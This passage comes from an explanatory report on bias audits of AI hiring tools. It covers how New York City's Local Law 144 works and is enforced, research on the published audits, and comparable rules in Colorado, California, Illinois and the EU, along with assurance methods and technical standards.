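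The fine for a first violation is up to $500, and for each later one it is between $500 and $1,500. Each day of illegal use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. They add that the law is unclear on whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting, so the real maximum could be much higher.

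### The required calculation

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The categories come from a federal workforce form, the EEO-1. In DCWP's examples there are two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which makes 14 combinations and 23 ratios in all. These are some of the figures from an example in which a tool screens résumés:

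| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Men and women are selected at about the same rate, but the categories that combine sex and race show a gap of ten percentage points between white and Black men. Native American women are the only group with a ratio below 0.8, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

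An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as Native American women do here. This avoids false alarms from tiny groups, but a minimum number of people would work better than a percentage. In a data set of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, easily enough for a reliable comparison. In a data set of 100, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a group of three.

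In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call for the city to drop the exception. They work for Eticas, which sells these audits. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders make up about 0.3 percent of New Yorkers in the census figures they cite, so auditors can nearly always omit them. Auditors must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted group, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

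### Whose applicants are in the data

An auditor normally has to use records of the tool's real decisions, which DCWP calls *historical data*. These records may come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The city sets no minimum contribution, and the employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. An employer that adds 200 applicants to a pool of 100,000 could reject every Black applicant without visibly changing the published ratio. Pooling can hide a lot even in less extreme cases, as the pymetrics records showed.

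If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use *test data*, meaning any data that isn't historical. DCWP lets the auditor decide what counts as significant and sets no standard for test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from. DCWP also forbids auditors to infer race or sex from names or other details. This prevents labelling errors that can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is, but if an employer never asked applicants about their race, its audit may include none of its own applicants.

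### What the median can hide

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these tools, the impact ratio compares *scoring rates* instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants.

Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and the employer interviews the 40 with the highest scores:

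| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Get an interview | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.33 |

The required audit would show no disparity, even though members of group A are three times as likely to get an interview, because it compares the share of each group scoring above the median, while the employer chooses from the top fifth of applicants.

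Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, another company that carries out the audits, made this criticism in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, and half of each group scores above 50, but the second group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, are 6 and 14, only 5 percent of the first group scores above 60, compared with 24 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.20. With a cut-off of 40, the first group does better, with 95 percent passing compared with 76 percent of the second. The city's first draft compared average scores, which would also have missed the problem.

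They also looked at 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models, using a cut-off of 50. For each model, they compared the impact ratios at the median with those at the company's cut-off, once for sex and once for ethnicity. In 4 of these 20 comparisons, the ratio was below 0.8 with one method but not the other. In three of the four, it was below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off. The two methods usually gave the same result, but this was one company with a cut-off in the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only the top few percent has more reason to worry that the results will differ.

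Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. Either measure would help a vendor whose customers use different cut-offs. An employer that knows its own cut-off can simply have the auditor calculate the ratio at that cut-off. Auditors may add this figure because the city's required calculations are only a minimum.

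### No pass mark

An employer can't fail the audit, because the law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP illustrates the scoring rate with an imaginary tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". Ten of the 14 combined groups in that example have ratios below 0.8, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Local Law 144 would require the employer to publish these figures but would let it keep using the tool. Anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights, rather than DCWP, handles complaints under the city's anti-discrimination law.

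The EEOC's vote to rescind the federal Guidelines doesn't affect the required ratios, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule.

The law sets no pass mark, and its supporters expected publicity to serve the same purpose. Applicants could avoid employers with poor results, and employers would then demand fairer tools from vendors. This works only if applicants can find the audits and learn something useful from them. Even a perfect audit would cover only sex and race or ethnicity. If an applicant, like Derek Mobley, alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, the audit would address only the race claim.

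### How many employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which recruit Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
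|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. These numbers don't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. Some don't use such tools. Others may use them in a way they think falls outside the definition, or send notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

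They also emailed the employers and got 26 replies. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the search had missed, which suggests that even a trained searcher can overlook a published audit. One company said it had stopped using AEDTs for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That might help applicants in the city, or it might just expose them again to whatever bias the human recruiters have.

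### What the published audits contain

The largest study of the audits themselves is by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including audits for about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. Many lacked information that a reader would need:

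| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use that the researchers could find, although the law requires one | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Job or position unclear | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, so the auditor had not compared every group with the most selected one | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The last figure seems to clash with the earlier study, in which Wright and colleagues found only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. At that rate, about one ratio in 43, roughly two in five audits with 23 ratios each would include a low one by chance alone. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or combinations of race and sex, rather than sex alone.

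Missing data could change many of these results. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, giving a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 30 percent and the ratio 0.60. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

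Those are worst cases, and the first one is very unlikely. Auditors could easily narrow the range, because they know what the tool decided about these applicants even if they don't know their race. In the example, if the tool selected 25 of the 50, the worst possible ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.72. The city only requires auditors to report how many applicants have missing data. The researchers recommend also reporting the tool's selection rate for those applicants.

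About one report in six used test data, and some of the data were useless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't reveal bias in the tool, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Using test data is legal, and DCWP has no standard that would rule out either dataset.

Audits that used real records had problems too. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results, probably because the companies' data was pooled. An applicant can't tell from one of these reports how that company's own applicants fared. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect, from the population figures in some audits, that the data didn't come from New York. They want audits to use only records from the past 12 months of hiring in or relevant to the city.

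### What auditors say about the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. Many of the auditors approved of the law's aims but described how easily an audit could go wrong. Vendors hold much of the data and have no obligation to share it, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes stopped employers from sharing what they had. One auditor said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

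The same auditor worried about how freely auditors can choose the data: "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor said their firm would never do this, but a reader of the published summary would have trouble spotting a firm that did. Cen and Alur write that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

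Some auditors inferred race and sex from names, although DCWP forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men and half women, because that is roughly true of the country. If someone assigned sexes to applicants at random to match that split, men and women would appear to do equally well whatever the tool did.

These interviews took place in the law's first six months, so practice may have improved since. The interviews help explain the high ratios in the first published audits. Some interviewees believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

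### One problem or seventeen

DCWP had looked at some of the same audits and found almost nothing wrong. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

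Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. DCWP hasn't confirmed these violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that performs these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

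All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had found audits they had published, so they had at least tried to comply. The comparison is strong evidence that DCWP's checks were superficial, but it can't show how many other employers failed to publish a required audit.

The state's auditors also tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75 percent of their test calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP staff had a workbook for investigating these cases and could consult the city's technology office, but they used neither when reviewing the 32 companies.

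DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better complaint handling can't help applicants who don't know they have something to complain about.

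### Why compliance is low

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone how they decided. Groves and colleagues found that vendors lobbied for a narrower definition while the city was drafting its rules. Civil-society groups warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt, but businesses wanted to keep it. The phrase stayed, along with a test that depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score, which the employer can change and applicants can't see.

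Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while one that posts nothing risks a fine that DCWP is unlikely to impose. Wright and colleagues think that lawyers may be advising clients not to publish. Federal enforcement is less of a risk now that the EEOC has turned away from disparate-impact cases, but private plaintiffs can still use the figures.

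Relying on complaints adds to the problem because DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. An applicant who received no notice will rarely know either, so the most serious violations are the hardest to report. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The state's auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The auditors' reading fits the law better, since the law lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and doesn't mention a complaint.

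Even an employer that wants to comply can have trouble doing so if it has no record of applicants' race and no access to the vendor's records. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had clients who thought a tool couldn't be biased if nobody had collected data on race or sex.

### The case for the law

One of the auditors they interviewed compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which is always a bit of a mess, but "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." Some evidence supports this view. The law has made figures on dozens of hiring tools public, and the critical studies exist only because employers had to publish. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into an open data set, so other researchers can now compare tools and auditors.

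The law also created paying work for auditors. At least 11 firms had produced audits by late 2024, and some began to develop common standards. Lam and colleagues' company, BABL AI, wrote about a sixth of the published reports. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software that does the required calculations at a fraction of the usual cost. They criticise much of the law but welcome it as a step towards standard, independent audits. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that audits had led clients to document their AI systems or give more of their staff a say in them.

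All of these people have a commercial interest in mandatory audits. The benefits they describe are real but go mostly to researchers, auditors and companies. None of the studies shows that applicants in New York now face less discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can find out while it remains unclear which employers use the tools. The public record is also easily lost, because employers often replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address and the city keeps no copies. Much of the record survives because Gerchick and colleagues archived it.

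They propose a public register in which employers must file an audit before they use a tool. This would preserve the record and make it easier to see who had complied. Employers that consider themselves exempt would still be missing, unless the city also made them file a short statement of which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would add spot checks, in which the regulator runs a small random sample of the audited systems to confirm that the data are genuine.

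### What the city changed in 2026

The city has not rewritten the audit requirements in response. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's main page on the law, still listed only the rule and the questions and answers from 2023.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), Local Law 25 of 2026, orders the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself. The law expires once the department delivers the report. It doesn't amend Local Law 144 and places no duty on private employers.

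Enforcement may be changing more than the rules are. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC, became DCWP's commissioner around the start of 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money and staff and predicts that it will be more aggressive. That forecast is about DCWP's work in general, which covers much more than hiring software. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the city was developing a broader strategy on AI's effects on workers and consumers.

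With more staff, DCWP could quickly re-examine the 32 companies whose audits the state questioned. Finding employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt will take longer, because investigators will have to ask each company which tools it uses and how it weighs their scores.

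## Laws and standards for AI audits elsewhere

New York City's bias-audit law is unusual in requiring employers to hire an outside auditor. Laws elsewhere mostly require less, such as telling people that software is involved in a decision or keeping records a regulator could inspect. Knowing which duties apply helps in planning an audit, because they determine what evidence will already exist.

| Law | Test for bias? | Keep records? | Tell people? | Hire an outside auditor? |
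|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed before it took effect | Yes, in impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 2027 | No | Three years | Before use and after a refusal | No |
| California's employment rules, since October 2025 | No, but testing can count in court | Four years | No | No |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Indirectly, through an exception for hiring tools | A written risk assessment | Before use and on request | No |
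| Illinois's employment law, since January 2026 | No | Not in the act itself | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes, by the provider | Yes | Yes | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | A yearly risk assessment | Yes | In published reports | Yes, every year |

### Colorado drops its duty to look for bias

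Colorado came closest to making American companies look for bias across many kinds of decisions. Its 2024 act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without these duties on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original act was due to take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to objections from industry and a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Polis had himself complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original act.

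The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is mainly about disclosure. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. The software's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. This definition is broader than New York City's. If an employer gives a résumé score, a written test and a reference check equal weight, the scoring software is exempt in New York but probably covered in Colorado.

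Suppose an employer in Denver rejects an applicant after software gives her a low score. The act gives her the following:

1. Before using the software, the employer must tell applicants about it. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language.
3. If she asks, the employer must tell her the tool's name, version and developer, and what types of personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed this on.
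4. She can have factual errors corrected. She can also ask a trained person with the power to change the decision to reconsider it, where this is "commercially reasonable".

She could correct a wrong graduation date but not the score itself, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She also wouldn't learn how the tool treats other people like her, so she couldn't tell whether it was biased. But she would know what tool the employer had used, and applicants in New York City seldom know that.

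Developers must tell employers about a tool's *known* limitations and risks. Since the act doesn't require testing, a developer that has never compared selection rates by race has no known racial disparity to report. An employer that wants test results should ask for them in the contract. Developers and employers must also keep records that show they complied. These can include version numbers and change logs, which would help an auditor identify which version of the software was used for past decisions. But the act doesn't require anyone to record applicants' race or sex, so the auditor may still be unable to compare groups.

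Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a company can fix a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time, although the law covers most employers, lenders and landlords in the state.

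The act's provisions on lawsuits may do more to encourage testing. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the court must divide the fault between the developer and the employer. Contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. A developer that can't pass on the cost of a lawsuit has a good reason to look for problems before it is sued.

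The start of enforcement is uncertain. In May 2026, a federal court considered xAI's request to block the 2024 act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the court barred the attorney general from acting on violations of that act or its replacement until two weeks after it rules on the request. The state's draft rules of October 2026 nevertheless kept the start date of January 1, 2027. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules instead.

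### California and Illinois

California applies its existing discrimination law to hiring software. Rules from the state's civil-rights regulator, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rules don't require employers to test for bias, but if someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how thorough and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A recent audit could therefore help an employer that fixed the problems it found and hurt one that ignored them. In July 2026, state lawmakers were advancing bills that would require testing, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

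A separate set of California privacy rules on automated decisions applies from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only larger businesses and only software that makes important decisions without human involvement. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter properly reads every application is therefore outside the rules. It is less clear whether the rules apply if the recruiter opens only the twenty highest-scoring applications, because the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

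Where the rules apply, a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. An exception covers tools that only assess whether someone can do a job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer would struggle to show this without testing the tool, so the exception may encourage bias audits even though the rules don't require them.

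An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally, and from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. The state ban on discriminatory effects does not depend on the federal rule that the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion attacked. To check compliance, an auditor should look for zip codes among the tool's inputs and measure selection rates in real decisions, because a matched-input test that varies only names would miss most of what the act prohibits.

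### The EU AI Act: strict duties, mostly self-assessed

The EU AI Act requires companies to look for bias in AI systems that it classes as "high-risk", such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also manage other risks, write technical documentation and make sure that the system keeps logs and that people can oversee it. Employers that use the system have lighter duties, such as keeping its logs and telling workers and applicants about it.

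Providers were supposed to meet these requirements from August 2, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. The European Union explains in the preamble to the amendments that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

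According to the law firm Cooley, a provider can keep selling a model after the deadline without meeting the duties if the model was already on the market and its design doesn't change significantly. This gives vendors a reason not to update an old hiring model, even if an update would make it fairer. An auditor should therefore ask when the model first went on sale and what has changed since.

#### How a provider assesses itself

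Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 43*, most providers do this themselves. Systems for hiring, education, credit, benefits and policing go through "internal control". The provider confirms that it has a suitable quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. This is a first-party audit, and no outsider has to see the evidence unless a regulator asks for it.

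Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their providers need an outside assessor (a *notified body*) unless they fully apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and officially cited. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union still describes biometrics as the only stand-alone category that can require an outside assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other categories if self-assessment doesn't work well enough.

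A provider that substantially modifies its system has to assess it again, but changes it planned for in the original documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Suppose a vendor's documentation says its hiring model will retrain every month on recent decisions. After two years, the model could treat groups quite differently without any new assessment. An auditor should ask for the retraining plan and compare impact ratios before and after several rounds of retraining.

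Providers can also conclude that their system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed that these providers no longer have to register their systems in an EU database. According to Cooley, the Parliament and the Council rejected this and kept a simplified form of registration. The database will give regulators a list of systems to check. In New York City, an employer that considers itself exempt leaves no public record of that decision.

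### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act goes further than New York City's law. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous twelve months and must agree not to sell any in the following twelve. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must also give the auditor access to its data and premises, whereas auditors in New York City depend on vendors to cooperate voluntarily. These safeguards reduce the conflict of interest, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

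The auditor must also reach a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to Lam and colleagues, this is the only regulation that requires auditors to disclose an outcome. If the verdict is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

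These verdicts are about legal duties but could easily be mistaken for verdicts on bias. One duty is to assess each year whether the service threatens fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and to take reasonable measures against the risks. If a platform showed engineering jobs mostly to men but had measured the gap and taken reasonable steps to reduce it, the auditor could give a positive verdict on this duty even if some of the gap remained. The auditor should give a negative verdict to a platform that never checked, even if its advertisements happened to reach men and women equally. Readers who want to know about bias itself have to look in the audit report for what the auditor tested, on which data and for which groups.

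### How an assurance engagement works

Accountants have long had to give verdicts that strangers can rely on. Their method is the *assurance engagement*, in which an independent practitioner compares evidence with criteria fixed beforehand and states an opinion. Lam and colleagues, whose company sells AI audits, adapt it for AI under the name "criterion audit". The criteria come from a law or standard and are public, so that readers know what the opinion means. The audit then has five steps:

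1. **Scope.** The auditor learns how the system works and who uses it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. **Documents.** The client submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a first view and asks for whatever is missing.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching the client's staff repeat a calculation.
4. **Report.** The auditor publishes whether the system met each criterion, the overall result and a formal opinion, along with what the audit covered and left out.
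5. **Certificate.** The system passes or fails.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 audit criteria for New York City's law. Eight concern how disparities are calculated, including whether the client has defined a favourable outcome and can justify the choice. Three concern governance and three the client's own risk assessment. The city requires only the calculation, but a correct calculation can still measure the wrong thing. In one of their examples, a client's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, who can then ask whether the ratios reflect who reaches that page.

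The governance criteria are meant to show whether anyone will act on the figures. The client must name a person responsible for bias and show that this person can influence changes to the product and was already doing the job before the audit began.

One of the criteria is out of date because it requires significance tests that satisfy the federal Guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC has voted to rescind. An auditor can keep using the same test but should now write it out in full in the criteria.

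#### How sure the auditor is

An assurance report states its *level of assurance*, meaning how much work supports the auditor's opinion. With *reasonable* assurance, the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the system meets the criteria in all important respects. With *limited* assurance, the auditor has done less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. A buyer who overlooks the difference could assume the system was fully tested when the auditor only conducted a few interviews.

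To decide how much testing they need, accountants divide the risk of wrongly approving something into three parts. The EU's rules for platform audits use the same three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In a bias audit, *inherent risk* is the chance that the tool has a serious disparity before anyone checks it. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks miss such a disparity, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 50 percent and control risk at 40 percent, and wants no more than a 5 percent chance of approving a tool with a serious disparity. The chance that a disparity exists and the company misses it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 25 percent. The audit must therefore catch at least three in four of the serious disparities that the company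 misses.

This helps the auditor work out how many applicants the audit needs. Small gaps take far more applicants to detect than large ones, so before collecting the data, the auditor has to decide how large a gap counts as serious.

The first two percentages are guesses, because nobody knows how many hiring tools have serious disparities or how often companies catch them. If the company's checks miss 80 percent of problems instead of 40, the chance of a wrong approval doubles to 10 percent. A cautious auditor can assume the company's checks catch nothing. The audit would then have to find a serious disparity nine times in ten.

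Accountants also have four standard opinions: the accounts are sound, they are sound except for a stated problem, they are unsound, or the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why, which is called a *disclaimer*. Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no agreed equivalent to these opinions. A disclaimer would be especially useful in bias audits. If a client never recorded applicants' race, the auditor could issue a disclaimer on racial bias instead of reporting that the audit found no disparity.

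### What each standard can certify

Auditors can also take their criteria from published standards. These cover quite different things, and a company's marketing may not make clear which one its certificate refers to:

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether any particular model is fair |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the certified organisations' models are fair |
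| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | How to treat unwanted bias in models that sort cases into classes or predict numbers | How much bias is acceptable |
| IEEE 7003 | A process for finding, reducing and documenting bias in a system | Whether the remaining bias is justified |
| prEN 18283, a European draft | How to assess and treat bias under the EU AI Act | Its final requirements, until the standards bodies approve it |

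ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and IEEE is an engineers' association that also publishes standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of the five. It covers an organisation's management system, which includes its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. A vendor could therefore hold a certificate while selling a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, provided it had followed its procedures for assessing and accepting that risk. The certificate is still useful to an auditor because a certified company should have records of what it tested and who approved the result.

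According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifying bodies so that they have the knowledge to judge an AI management system. Accreditation bodies use it to check the certifiers. A buyer of hiring software relies on an accreditor who checks a certifier, who checks the vendor's procedures, and none of them necessarily tests the software. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls this kind of problem a "regress of mistrust", in which auditors need more and more auditing.

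An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show compliance with the EU AI Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality-management system the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. Colorado's repealed act, by contrast, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the benchmarks for a company's risk programme.

The two documents on bias are closer to what a bias auditor needs. ISO/IEC TS 12791 is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full standard, and European standards bodies adopted it in 2024. Under IEEE 7003, developers identify the people a system affects, check whether the data represent them and keep a record called a bias profile. An auditor can use either document to judge whether a developer looked for bias in a sensible way, but still needs to measure the outcomes.

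### The European draft on bias

The document with the most legal weight may be prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, which is meant to support the AI Act. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives November 2024 as the start of the work and November 2026 as the date of the public draft. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design.

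It has no legal effect yet. The remaining steps are:

1. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft in a public enquiry.
2. The national bodies hold a formal vote, which the organisers may skip if the enquiry goes well.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the AI Act.
5. The Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

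Only the last step creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Providers don't have to use the standard, but those who don't must show by other means that they comply.

In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC said they wanted the key AI standards ready by the end of 2026. A draft that became public only in November will almost certainly miss that target. If the remaining steps take more than a year, providers of hiring tools will have to meet the Act's duties on bias in December 2027 without an official standard to follow.

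### Should technical committees decide what is fair?

The law requires providers to deal with bias but gives few details, so the committee has to supply them. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that this hands difficult questions of rights to bodies with mainly technical expertise. The COMPAS dispute illustrates the difficulty, because the tool's flags were equally reliable across groups but its error rates differed. A committee that required either kind of equality would be deciding who is harmed by a tool's mistakes, and requiring neither would leave that decision to providers.

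Davis and Schmidt say this creates a dilemma. The experts lack the authority to settle such questions on their own, but they may wait forever for industry, consumer groups and governments to agree. Any resulting standard could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt find that ISO/IEC TS 12791 and a related European report avoid the hardest questions.

The case for standards is mostly practical. Legislators can't write detailed rules for every kind of AI, and experts can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. Standards also give companies a clear way to comply. Davis and Schmidt accept these advantages and concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding a better one within the Act. The Commission has tried to keep some control. In January 2025 it told the standards bodies to bring in expertise on fundamental rights.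 It also sends observers to their meetings and will review each standard before citing it. That review is a safeguard, but it comes at the end, when rejecting a standard would mean another delay.

#### Who takes part

Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. The work takes a lot of time, which large companies can spare more easily than charities or trade unions. Lam and colleagues consider the fear of corporate capture justified. CEN-CENELEC reply that their committee has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standards, including small businesses, academics and campaign groups, and that a task group works on inclusiveness. The Commission adds that an EU-backed programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. These replies show that many kinds of groups can take part, but not how much influence each has over the text.

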